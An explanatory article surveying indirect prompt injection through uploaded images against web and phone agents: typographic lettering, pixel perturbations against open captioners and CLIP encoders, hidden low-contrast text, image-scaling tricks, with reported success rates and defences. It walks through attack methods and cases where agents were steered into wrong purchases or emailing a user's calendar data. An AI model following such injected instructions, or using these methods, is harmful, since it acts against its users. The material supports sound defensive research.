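# Indirect prompt injection through user-uploaded images against web and GUI agents

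## How web agents see a page and how other people's images reach them

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating. A graphical user interface (GUI) agent does similar work on a whole computer or phone, through its screen. Many of these agents run on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, including the agent's next action. Much of what they look at is user-generated content, the text and images that ordinary account holders post on a site. A stranger can alter an uploaded picture to divert the agent from its user's task.

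Suppose a user asks an agent to find a used red bicycle under $200 nearby on a classifieds site. The site returns a page of listings, each with a title, a price and a photo. One seller has altered their photo, though to a person scrolling past it still looks like a picture of a bicycle. The altered photo causes the agent to open that listing, message the seller and report a good match, even though the bicycle is blue and costs $350. The seller did this using only the site's normal photo upload, without breaking into the site, the agent or the user's account.

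### From page to click

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step loop between a seller's photo and an agent's click, then presents its own attack framework, WebMirage.

1. **Observe.** The software around the model captures the current page. The result usually has two parts: a screenshot, and a list of the things on the page that the agent could act on. Each item in the list gets a label. The red bicycle in the second row might be number 21.
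2. **Choose.** The model receives the user's request together with this observation and writes a free-form answer, often with some reasoning: number 21 fits the description, so the next action is to click 21.
3. **Extract.** Ordinary program code searches that answer for a command. It keeps "click 21" and throws the explanation away.
4. **Execute.** The software looks up which element carries label 21 and clicks it. The page changes, and the loop starts again.

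The labels are valid only while the page stays the same. If a new listing pushes the others down, label 21 may now refer to a helmet. An attacker who wants the agent to click on a particular listing therefore can't rely on a fixed number. Only the command is extracted from the model's output and sent to the browser, so an image that changes only the model's explanation changes nothing the user would notice on the site.

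Commercial tools follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Computer use* documentation describes a loop in which a developer sends the model a task, inspects the call it returns, runs the actions in order and sends back a new screenshot, repeating until the model stops asking for actions. The model acts on the browser only through the developer's application. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends a variant in which the model writes a short script to operate the interface. One answer can then contain several actions, loops and conditions, so a misled agent can also do more before it next looks at the page.

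### What the model receives

How much of the seller's photo reaches the model depends on what the first step passes to it. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for web agents whose tasks require looking at pictures, describes the main options.

| Input | What it is | Can the pixels of an uploaded photo change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Page code | The HTML of the page, as a tree of elements | No. The code points to the photo and does not contain what it shows. |
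| Accessibility tree | A simplified text outline of the page, made for screen readers and similar aids | No, unless the agent's builder adds captions to it. |
| Screenshot | The page as a person would see it | Yes, in the patch where the photo appears. |
| Numbered marks | A screenshot with a box and a number on every element that the agent can click or fill in | Yes, in the same patch. The agent's own software draws the numbers. |
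| Image captions | A sentence about each image, from a separate captioning model | Yes. The sentence depends on the photo. |

A seller can put words into the page code and the accessibility tree by typing them into the title or description. This is an attack through text, which the site's moderators and other users can read.

Koh and colleagues ran a captioning model over every image on the page and added each caption to the accessibility tree as alt text, the short description that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them. This gives even a text-only model some idea of what the photos show. It also lets a seller who can control the caption put a line of text into the agent's input, beside text that the site wrote.

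Developers accept this exposure because agents do worse without images. In the original VisualWebArena tests, GPT-4 completed 7.25% of the tasks with only the accessibility tree and 12.75% with captions added. GPT-4V, which accepts images, reached 15.05% when it was also given screenshots and 16.37% with numbered marks. People completed about 89% of a sample of the same tasks. Images helped because a caption leaves out most of what a picture contains, and that remains true even though current models are far stronger than those of early 2024. One task showed a skyline and asked for that city's forum. The captioning model produced "city skyline with many tall buildings", which could describe many cities, but the agent that received the image used company logos on two towers to identify Pittsburgh.

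Current products combine these inputs and let the model choose among them. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude models can request the accessibility tree, the page's plain text or a screenshot, and can zoom in on part of the screen. Anthropic advises developers to have the model read the tree first, since it often costs less than a screenshot, and to use screenshots where layout or images matter. An agent that looks up a setting in a help page may therefore never see anyone's photos, while one that compares used bicycles has to look at the sellers' pictures. A GUI agent may have no choice. Anthropic's separate tool for operating a whole desktop, for example, works only through screenshots and screen coordinates.

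### Instructions and data in one stream

A photo that reaches the model still has to change what the model does. It can do this through prompt injection, a term used since 2022 for an attack in which input gets a language model to depart from the instructions it was meant to follow. People at first pictured the attacker as the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) considered other attackers and introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for an attack that reaches a model through content it reads during a task rather than through its user's request.

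Greshake and colleagues' targets included Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. A sidebar in the Edge browser let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, and they found that instructions in a page's code, invisible to the user, could steer the conversation. They listed social media posts among the places where an attacker could leave such instructions. They also expected that models that accept images would let attackers hide prompts in pictures, and built an early example.

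A language model may follow orders from a web page because it has no separate channel for orders. It takes in everything so far and predicts the next token, a small piece of text. Databases had a similar problem when attackers slipped commands written in SQL, the language databases use, into web forms that expected a name or an address. Developers now use parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the user's text so that the database never runs that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models offer no way to apply such a fix. He describes the result as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with privileges that somebody without them can trick into acting on their behalf. In the bicycle case, the seller cannot send messages from the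 user's account, but may be able to get the agent, which can, to do it.

Developers try to mark the difference with tags that label each part of a chat model's input as coming from the developer, the user, a tool such as a browser, or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags have the intended effect inside the model. They put identical passages inside different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to tell which tag surrounded the text. Because the passages were identical, the probe could only pick up the effect of the tags. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included text in the style of the model's own reasoning. That text's score on the probe's measure of "this is my reasoning" depended on its style and hardly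 at all on its tags: it was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words.

The same measure predicted how often real attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, the success rate was 2% where the probe found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most. These experiments explain why a label reading "this came from a web page" is a weak barrier, but they used text, so it is unclear how strongly the effect applies to words inside a photo.

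A stronger claim comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, who argue that no amount of training can make the separation perfect as long as trusted and untrusted input share one internal representation. Part of their argument is a standard result from statistics. Suppose that trusted and untrusted pieces are equally common, and that a perfect detective has to tell from the model's internal representation of a piece which kind it is. The lowest error rate the detective can reach is

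error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the detective still gets 5% wrong. Only at exactly 1 does the error vanish.

It is debatable how much this settles. The overlap is certain where words enter the model, because a word like "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, an overlap in the deeper layers, which determine what the model does. "Not perfect" could also mean an error rate of one in twenty or one in a billion. The result also doesn't cover systems that keep the decision outside the model, for instance by having separate software approve or block actions.

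A screenshot combines the site's buttons, the genuine listings and the altered photo into one grid of pixels, with nothing to mark who supplied which pixels. Anthropic tells developers to treat everything a page supplies as untrusted and writes that "Claude sometimes follows instructions found in page content" even when they conflict with the developer's own. OpenAI's guide also warns that page content can influence the model.

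### An attacker with an ordinary account

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard threat model for uploaded images, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker is a legitimate user of the platform, such as a seller or someone posting on a forum. They can change their own listing or post, but not other people's content, the site's design, the agent's model or instructions, or the user's request. Every page therefore has a trusted part and an untrusted part, and the attacker can write only in the untrusted part.

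In the image version of the attack, the seller can alter one picture. In tests by Wu and colleagues, that picture made up less than 5% of the pixels the agent received. They consider this version more realistic than planting text in a description because a slightly altered photo is harder to spot and easier to deny.

The seller also faces considerable uncertainty. Han and colleagues, who use a similar threat model, point out that the attacker has to finish the image before knowing the exact request, which listings will appear beside the image, where on the page it will appear or what label it will get. The agent may also never open the page. Wu and colleagues removed that last uncertainty from their experiments by starting each run where the altered content appears, so their success rates describe agents that have already encountered it. The attack's success rate across all shopping trips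 would be lower.

An attacker who controls the whole page has a much easier job than a seller who can only upload a photo. They can rewrite the text, add hidden elements, move the buttons and change every pixel of the screenshot, and they know the layout because they made it. WebInject, an attack that alters pixels across the entire page, assumes this kind of control. If the seller's photo fills 5% of the view, the page owner has twenty times as many pixels to work with, so a high success rate from such a study is weak evidence of what one seller can do with one photo. However, the page owner has to get the agent to visit a hostile site or take over a respectable one, while the seller's photo is on a marketplace that the user chose and trusts.

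Trying this out on a live marketplace would put real people at risk, so researchers often work on copies. VisualWebArena provides three sites that a laboratory can run on its own machines:

- a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, each with a title, a description and a photo, which Koh and colleagues collected from Craigslist over three weeks and stripped of personal details;
- a shop with product data and pictures from Amazon;
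- a forum in the manner of Reddit, with 31,464 posts.

The benchmark has 910 tasks, and a program scores each run by checking the agent's answer or the final state of the site, for example whether the right item is in the basket. All three sites rely on images that people supply, which makes them suitable for studying hostile uploads. Wu and colleagues used them to build VWA-Adv, a set of 200 adversarial tasks, and reached attack success rates of up to 67%.

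The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as their control over the page. A *white-box* attacker has the target model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and can use them to calculate which small changes to an image push the output towards a chosen result. A *black-box* attacker doesn't have these parameters, but can build the image using other models they do have access to and hope for *transfer*, which is when an attack built on one model also works on another.

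An agent can combine a closed commercial model with a captioning model that anyone can download, and Wu and colleagues exploited this combination. Han and colleagues assume full access to the agent's code and to an openly available model while they prepare the picture, but no access to the running agent afterwards. They present this as a measure of the worst case. The assumption fits agents built from open models, but their work does not by itself show that a seller could attack a closed agent in the same way.

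### Three ways for a picture to steer an agent

The simplest attack for the seller on the classifieds site is to write on the photo. *Typographic injection* places an instruction in an image as written text, which the model reads much as it would read a shop sign in the background. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works internally, but people may be able to read the text too.

The alternative is an *adversarial perturbation*, a set of small pixel changes computed to alter a model's output while leaving the picture almost unchanged to people. It can make the model perceive the blue bicycle as red, or make the caption give a lower price than the listing does. The model may then reason sensibly from a false description and choose the listing because it seems to be what the user wanted.

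An attacker can also compute a perturbation to make the model output a particular command, such as a click on this listing. The attack can work even if the model doesn't mistake the blue bicycle for a red one.

These routes overlap. Wu and colleagues also used perturbations to make a captioning model write an instruction as its caption, so the main model received a plain-text instruction from a photo in which no person could have found one. Definitions of prompt injection also vary. Han and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that contain instructions and treat perturbations separately. Under the broader definition, an attack through content that the model reads during a task, all of these are indirect prompt injection.

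Researchers limit how much a perturbation can alter an image by setting a *perturbation budget*, the largest change they allow to any pixel value. A digital photo normally stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. With a budget of 16, a value of 120 can move anywhere from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 can move from 234 to 255, the maximum. In symbols, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the whole set of changes, ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one, and ε is the budget. Wu and colleagues write their budget as 16/256 and Han and colleagues write theirs as 16/255, a negligible difference.

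The budget limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. A thumbnail of 200 by 200 pixels holds 120,000 values, and the attacker may shift every one of them by up to 16 steps in whatever direction helps. These shifts, each at most about 6% of the scale, can together change the model's answer. Wu and colleagues call their limit a common standard for imperceptible changes, while Han and colleagues write, more cautiously, that it helps to keep the picture visually similar. The same 16 steps are easier to hide in a photo of a bicycle against a hedge than against a plain white wall.

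## Instructions written as text inside an image

Sellers often write a price, a phone number, or the word "sold" on their photos. In a typographic injection, the seller of the blue bicycle adds a sentence meant for the agent instead of the buyer. Whether the injection works depends on whether the agent's model treats the sentence as an instruction or as a detail about the bicycle.

### How lettering becomes a command

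A vision-language model has to read text in images to operate a screen, because button labels, menus and prices all arrive as pixels in the screenshot. The lettering on a user's uploaded bicycle photo arrives the same way. Tagging the whole screenshot as coming from the browser doesn't distinguish that lettering from the site's real buttons, because the tag covers both.

Developers can't train the model to ignore every on-screen instruction, because many are legitimate. At checkout, for example, a shopper has to enter a postcode, accept the terms and press "continue", and an agent that ignored these instructions couldn't complete the purchase. The model has to distinguish the instructions that serve the user's task from those that don't, and a sentence in a photo can look like one that does.

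Text in an image can also mislead an agent whose language model accepts no images. Some agents, such as the phone agent VisionTasker, read the screen with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into text, and pass the result to the language model. In *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) put an instruction on a product photo. VisionTasker mistook the writing for a button and passed all of it to its language model as the button's description.

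A filter that inspects only page text misses the instruction because the page code only links to the photo. Li, Cao and colleagues point out in *AgentTypo* (2025) that detectors that look for improbable word sequences also miss it, because the words exist only as pixels. A defender has to read every image separately, which takes time, and then distinguish instructions to the agent from the slogans and phrases like "message me for details" that honest sellers put on their pictures.

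Before web agents existed, experiments had found that text written on a picture could mislead an image classifier, a model that names what a picture shows. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, such text cut vision-language models' performance on classification tasks by 42.07%, and countermeasures reduced the loss to 13.90%. Text that misleads a web agent can also cause it to take actions, such as buying something.

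### What one photo can achieve

AgentTypo measures how effectively a seller can attack an agent with text in an image, without access to the agent's model. Li and colleagues wrote a program that varied the text's position, size, colour, contrast, transparency and number of lines. The program searched for versions that other vision-language models, standing in for the unknown target, would repeat when asked to describe the image. It also tried to keep the image close to the original on a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. In the full system, a language model also rewrote the text after failed attempts.

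Li and colleagues ran the attack on 77 tasks from VWA-Adv, across its classifieds, shopping and forum sites. Depending on the task, the attacker wanted the agent to report something false, such as a wrong price or email address, or to take an action, such as adding an item to the basket or posting a comment. They ran each attack three times and counted it as a success only if a language model judged that all three runs matched the attacker's target. Each agent received a screenshot with numbered marks, plus captions that its own model had written for each image.

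| Model behind the agent | Lettering, photo only | Pixel changes, photo only | Lettering, with the agent's text input altered too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 44% | 22% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 17% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 12% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 31% | 14% | 52% |

The first column of results applies to a seller with a photo. For the last column, Li and colleagues also replaced the attacked image's caption, in the text that accompanies the screenshot, with the attacker's instruction. A seller can type a misleading description but can't normally write directly into the agent's input, so the 68% in the paper's abstract applies to a stronger attacker than the one in the bicycle case.

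The middle column shows Li and colleagues' rerun of the perturbation attack by Wu and colleagues. Text in the image did better, mainly because it can carry exact information. It got the agent to report a wrong email address in 65% of cases, while the perturbation attack never did. The gap was smaller for a wrong colour, which the agent reported in 42% of cases with text and 14% with perturbation.

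Rewording the text seems to have added little when the attacker could alter only the photo. A simpler version of AgentTypo, which changed how the text looked but not what it said, scored between 32% and 45% across the five models, while the full system scored between 31% and 45%. Better wording helped once the attacker could also alter the text input.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so their success rates can't be used to estimate those of current commercial agents, which other researchers have tested separately. Written text's advantage over pixel changes in conveying exact details is more likely to last, because it comes from what each method can encode.

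Li and colleagues also tested a defence in which a smaller captioning model checked each image first, and the agent skipped any image found to contain an instruction. On GPT-4o, this cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 21%. The 68% was for the stronger attacker, so it is unclear how much the check would help against a photo alone, which succeeded 45% of the time without the check. They warn that the check slows the agent considerably on pages with many images. They don't report how many harmless photos it blocked, which could determine whether anyone would use it on a marketplace where many photos contain text.

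### From a product photo to a whole phone screen

Yang and colleagues had obtained much higher rates in 2024. They set up a shopping page on which one product was clearly better, with higher sales, better ratings and a lower price. On the photo of the worse product, they placed an instruction to choose it. Four agents that worked from screenshots chose the worse product in 100% of trials, and the text-based agents chose it in 94.4%. The researchers averaged these results over several positions of the text and confirmed beforehand that the agents could complete the task without an attack.

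The result is now of historical interest, and it came from a scene the researchers built by hand. They also tried the matching attacks on Android in the Wild, a public collection of recorded phone tasks. MobileAgent, one of the agents that had chosen the wrong product every time, took the attacker's chosen action in only 27.3% of these cases, but it did something other than the correct action in 90.1%. Planted text could make this agent act incorrectly far more reliably than it could make it take a particular action.

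A version of MobileAgent with long-term memory, a store of tutorials and user habits that it consults during a task, was easier to steer, at 57.3%. Yang and colleagues asked it to describe the screen and found that it was more likely to notice small details, including the planted text, which made it more vulnerable.

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to other kinds of user-generated content. Its benchmark, MIRAGE-Mobile for short and unrelated to WebMirage, starts from 96 ordinary screenshots of ten phone apps, including Amazon, Facebook, WhatsApp, TikTok and X. Software finds places on each screen where an account holder could have written something, composes text to suit each place and draws it into the screenshot in the app's style. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots, each paired with a harmless request from the user and one action the attacker wants instead,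 such as following an account, granting a permission or waiting.

Only some of the text in Guo and colleagues' benchmark is inside an image. The app itself renders the text of posts, comments, reviews, messages, user names and file names on the screen. The exception is uploaded photos and videos, which the benchmark calls media regions, where the software drew a caption into the picture. Guo and colleagues don't report success rates separately for the two groups, so their results can't show what a photo alone would achieve.

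An agent that works only from screenshots receives both a text comment and a caption inside an uploaded photo as pixels. The two are very different for the company defending the app, which stores every comment as text and can scan it before any agent opens the page. To scan a caption inside a photo, the company first has to extract the text from the image.

Guo and colleagues gave each agent one altered screenshot and the user's request, and counted a success if its next action was the attacker's. The rates for the five models were close together:

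- GPT-4o-mini: 30.2%
- Qwen3-VL-8B: 28.9%
- GLM-4.5V: 28.6%
- Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B: 25.0%
- Qwen3-VL-32B: 23.0%

The attack's success rate depended far more on the requested action than on which model ran the agent. Averaged over the five models, the text succeeded 72% of the time when it asked the agent to wait, 40% for following an outside link, 20% for granting a permission, and 8% for going back a screen. Waiting wastes the user's time, which is less harmful than granting an unwanted permission. Without the waiting cases, the average falls from about 27% to about 22% over the remaining ten kinds of action.

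Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the planted text. Guo and colleagues wrote the user's requests so that at least three places on the screen were plausible things to tap, including the places where they would plant text. An agent could therefore tap the attacker's comment because that was a reasonable response to a vague request. Running the same requests on the unaltered screenshots would have shown how often that happens, and Guo and colleagues list the lack of this comparison as a limitation. They also tested single steps on stored screenshots, so it's unknown whether an agent would have detected its mistake on the next screen. Four of the five models are open-weight, and none is an agent built specifically for phones.

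### Text that people do not see

In the examples so far, a person could in principle see the text. Two disclosures from 2025 concern commercial products that processed text their users had little chance of noticing.

Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can act on sites where the user is logged in. Users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025), Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the competing browser maker Brave, reported that attackers could use this feature to give the assistant instructions. They hid text in an image by making its colour so close to the background that people overlook it, though software can still detect the difference in pixel values. Comet extracted the words, possibly by OCR, and passed them to its language model without separating them from the user's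 question. The assistant could then carry out the hidden instructions with its browser tools.

This was a demonstration without a reported success rate. It also required the user to take the screenshot, whereas a web agent takes its own at every step.

Chaikin and Sahib reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Their timeline records neither a reply nor a fix. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the company had fixed a different flaw, which Brave had disclosed in August.

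Before Comet's launch, Perplexity had also commissioned an audit from the security firm Trail of Bits, described in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). In one test, text on web pages that posed as the user's request got the agent to send the contents of a Gmail account to an outside address. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company find and close such gaps before launch. Brave found the screenshot problem about three months after Comet's first release.

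Researchers at Perplexity have since helped build a screenshot detector, described in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained and tested it on 38,675 pairs of web pages, one with an injection and one without. They kept a pair only if the injection appeared in all four versions of the page: its HTML, a plain-text version, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. An instruction that exists only in a photo's pixels would fail that check, so a good score on this benchmark is little evidence of how well the detector finds instructions in photos.

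Chaikin and Sahib want browser makers to isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, and to let the assistant open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks, until they can reliably separate the user's request from web content. Isolation limits what a misled assistant can reach, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from following the faint text.

Many services shrink large pictures before a model processes them. Each pixel in the smaller copy represents several pixels of the original, so fine detail can disappear and new patterns can emerge, such as wavy bands on a striped shirt in a thumbnail. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports images in which the new pattern was readable text. The model therefore receives an instruction that a person looking at the normal, full-size picture doesn't see.

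The firm demonstrated this on several Google products (the Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, and Google Assistant on an Android phone) and on Genspark, another company's AI service. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image while the model worked from the shrunken one. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the tool emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker without asking for confirmation.

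This report relies on a summary by AllMind AI, a news aggregator, for Google's response. According to the summary, Google acknowledged the research but said that it was not a vulnerability in the default configuration, since a user first had to disable a safeguard. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration of Zapier, a service that connects apps, which set the Gemini tool to trust Zapier's actions without confirmation. Both accounts can be true, because Zapier's default settings disabled Google's safeguard. Users who accepted those settings may not have realised that they had given up the confirmation step. Google's reply, as summarised, also does not address the mismatch between the two images.

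Trail of Bits recommends that services stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. If a service has to transform an image, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive. The firm considers the strongest measure to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action.

A preview is of little use to someone who has sent an agent to look through two hundred bicycle listings, but the scaling attack is also harder to carry out on a marketplace. In all the demonstrations, a user supplied the picture directly. On a marketplace, the browser has usually resized the photo to fit the page before the agent takes its screenshot, so a person looking at the same page would see much the same picture. The risk is greater if the agent fetches the original file and shrinks it separately, for example to write a caption. An attacker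 would also need to know how the system shrinks images, which Trail of Bits had to work out for each product before its images succeeded.

### What the attacker needs, and what gives the text away

Plain lettering isn't tied to any one model, so Li and colleagues could use the same method against products from three companies.

Written instructions need space. Yang and colleagues also tried putting them on app icons, where the attack succeeded in 2.17% of cases. Attacks that only had to make the agent misread an app's name succeeded in 35.16%, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to the room a whole instruction takes up. A small listing photo may pose a similar problem, particularly if the site compresses it until the letters blur.

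Legible text is also easier to notice. Li and colleagues concede that high success rates currently require fairly conspicuous lettering, even though they use a program to hide it. They argue that users may trust an agent enough not to check the pages it visited. That is plausible for the buyer, but the marketplace's moderators and other shoppers can still see the photo and report it.

Software can also look for the text, but checking whether a screenshot looks authentic is a poor way to find it. Guo and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether each MIRAGE-Mobile screenshot was an authentic, unmodified screen. It flagged 58.7% of the altered screenshots, but also 36.5% of the clean ones. In a separate analysis, they found no relation between how realistic a screenshot looked and whether the attack succeeded, so discarding the least realistic screenshots would not remove the most effective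 attacks.

Wording mattered more for detection. The model flagged 70% of the screenshots that told the agent to wait, which Guo and colleagues attributed to commanding phrases that sounded out of place. It flagged only 41% of those meant to make the agent follow an account, where the text resembled ordinary content. Attacks that told the agent to wait were also the most successful kind, while those meant to make it follow an account succeeded 17% of the time. An attacker who makes the text less like an order may therefore escape a filter but lose much of the effect on the agent.

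The agent's own model may also resist the text. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SeeClick, an agent with a model fine-tuned to operate screens, followed planted instructions less often than MobileAgent, which ran on the general-purpose GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues suggest that SeeClick tended to keep to the user's original request, but also that its underlying model was less capable of carrying out the attacker's task.

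## Altered photos that change what the agent thinks it sees

An adversarial perturbation can make the agent see the blue bicycle as red without leaving any lettering for shoppers or moderators to read.

Wu and colleagues measured how well this works on the 200 tasks of VWA-Adv, in which a seller can alter one picture that fills less than 5% of the page. The 2024 version of the paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (Wu, Koh and colleagues), gives separate success rates for different kinds of attacker goal. The later version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, mostly combines the results across goals and adds tests of agents that check their own work.

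### The tasks and the attacker's goals

To make each task, Wu and colleagues took one from VisualWebArena and ran their best agent, GPT-4V with a separate captioning model, on it without an attack. If the agent failed, they picked another task, because failure on a task the agent can't do anyway reveals little about whether an attack misled it. This filter removed most of the benchmark, since the agent completed only 17% of the full set. It completed 82% of the tasks that remained.

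The researchers then randomly picked one picture the agent had seen and wrote a goal for the attacker that differed from the user's. At the end of each run, a program checked whether the agent had reached the attacker's goal, for example by looking in the shopping basket or searching the agent's answer for a false price. The researchers defined each goal by its outcome rather than by a particular click, since the seller can't know which number the listing will have.

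Some attacks aim to make the agent wrong about an item, which Wu and colleagues call *illusioning*. In one example, a user asks for the planter with the most plants, and the seller of a single planter alters its photo so that the agent sees five. Other tasks involve an item's colour, material, price, mileage or number of reviews, or the seller's email address.

Attackers can also redirect the task itself, which the researchers call *goal misdirection*. The agent might upvote the attacker's post, leave a comment the user didn't ask for, or tell the user that a product is no longer available. In one template, the user asks the agent to offer a lower price and the attacker wants it to offer a higher one.

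A redirected task tends to show up in the agent's log, but a false belief about a photo may not. An upvote clearly doesn't fit a request to find a seller's email address. The log of the planter purchase, however, would show that the agent compared the products and added the one it believed had the most plants to the basket. Someone checking that log against the user's request would need to look at the photo to find the error.

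### Attacking the captioner or the encoder

Many agents that Wu and colleagues studied used a small open model to caption images, because a page can hold twenty small pictures and sending each one to a large commercial model would be slow and expensive. Because the captioning model is open, an attacker can work on an exact copy of it.

A captioner assigns a probability to every possible caption and writes a highly probable one. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how each pixel value affects the probability of a caption of their choice, then adjust the photo, within a limit on how much it may change, until the captioner writes that caption. The caption doesn't have to describe a picture. Wu and colleagues got captioners to produce orders to the agent and claims about who the seller was.

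If the agent has no open component, the attacker can't calculate anything about it directly. Wu and colleagues instead used public *image encoders*, the parts of vision-language models that convert a picture into a list of numbers for the rest of the model to use. CLIP, a public family of models, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and the two are trained to give similar numbers to a photo and a matching description. The attack alters the blue bicycle's photo so that its numbers move towards those for "a red bicycle" and away from those for "a blue bicycle". The researchers did this against several CLIP models at once so that the altered photo would be more likely to work on an encoder they couldn't examine.

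The researchers didn't know whether any of the four commercial models they tested used CLIP, but the attack had some effect on all of them, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google describes as built for several kinds of input from the start. When they inspected GPT-4V's descriptions of the altered pictures, 58% matched the intended false description, and 71% did for goals about visible properties such as colour. The same attack never produced a wrong email address in the rerun by Li and colleagues.

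### How often the attacks succeeded

For GPT-4o, the attack success rate depended heavily on where the captions came from. An attack counted as successful if the checking program found that the attacker's goal had been met.

| What GPT-4o received | Attack | Captions that served the attacker's goal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and captions from an open captioner | On the captioner | 92% | 31% |
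| Screenshot and its own captions | On public encoders | 38% | 19% |
| Screenshot without captions | On public encoders | none used | 10% |

The study's headline success rate of 67% is for the older GPT-4V, attacked through an open captioner. Against GPT-4o, instructions typed into the listing's text succeeded in 40% of cases, while the altered photo succeeded in 31% without adding any visible text. An open captioner therefore gives a seller who alters a photo much of the influence of one who types instructions to the agent.

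GPT-4V could often see that the captions were wrong. When Wu and colleagues showed it the altered pictures from the captioner attack on their own, it described 95% of them accurately and never produced the attacker's caption. Inside the agent, the same model followed the false captions most of the time. It had the correct picture and an incorrect sentence about that picture, and it acted on the sentence. (Asking the main model to write its own captions cut the captioner attack on false beliefs to about 5%, though it left the encoder attack available.)

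The first version of the study shows which goals were hardest to achieve:

| Main model | False belief, open captioner | Redirected task, open captioner | False belief, own captions | False belief, no captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 43% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 26% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 34% | 18% |

The first two columns of results come from the captioner attack and the last two from the encoder attack.

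GPT-4o's 11% on redirected tasks stands out. Wu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained it on an *instruction hierarchy*, which teaches a model to prioritize instructions from developers and users over those from other sources. This is a guess, since they had no access to the training. Such training would also explain why GPT-4o did so much worse on false beliefs. A caption that describes the blue bicycle as red contains no instruction, so learning to refuse stray instructions would not teach a model to reject it.

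In this table, the encoder attack's figures for GPT-4o are 34% and 18%, nearly twice the 19% and 10% in the later version. The later figures pool both kinds of goal, so a gap of about this size would be expected if the encoder attack seldom redirected a task. That would make sense for an attack that can change what a picture seems to show but is poor at conveying a command.

Wu and colleagues stress that captions make agents both more useful and easier to attack. GPT-4V completed 82% of the tasks with an open captioner and 60% without captions, so a developer had a good reason to accept the risk. But GPT-4o barely benefited in their tests, completing 74% with the captioner and 73% without, while attacks meant to give it false beliefs succeeded 48% of the time through the captioner and 18% without one. The researchers had selected the tasks using an agent with a captioner, which should have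 favoured captions. A separate captioner may therefore add a weakness and little benefit once a model can see small pictures well for itself.

A seller also needs a photo that works on more than one customer's request. Wu and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded, changed the user's request, and ran the agent again from the same page. Against GPT-4o, 67% of the captioner attacks and 56% of the encoder attacks succeeded again. Against GPT-4V, 87% and 61% did. These rates are higher than the ordinary success rates because they count only photos that had already worked once, but they show that an altered photo can work for more than one request.

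### The size of the photo and the words around it

When GPT-4o writes its own captions, it receives the seller's photo separately and at a useful size. In a screenshot, the photo is small and surrounded by titles, prices and other products. Wu and colleagues suspected that this difference explained why the encoder attack did worse without captions, so they ran a simplified test to separate the effects of size and text.

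In one experiment, the model was given four pictures on a blank background, with the altered one first, and had to pick the one that matched the attacker's false description. In half of the conditions, it also received text about the original image.

| Size of photo and of screenshot, in pixels | Success without other text | Success with other text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 in 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
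| 128 in 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 512 | 55% | 38% |

The attack succeeded more often with larger photos, and accurate text made it less successful in every condition. The amount of detail in the photo may matter as well as its share of the screenshot. A 128-pixel photo takes up more of a 512-pixel screenshot than a 256-pixel photo does of a 2,048-pixel one, yet with accurate text present, the attack succeeded 22% of the time with the first and 33% with the second. The rates are mainly useful for comparing conditions, because a model that guessed among four pictures would pick the altered one a quarter of the time.

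Wu and colleagues expect mobile apps to be more exposed because they show larger pictures and fewer words. By the same reasoning, when an agent opens a listing or zooms in on the photo, the attacker's image fills more of its view while it is deciding whether to buy.

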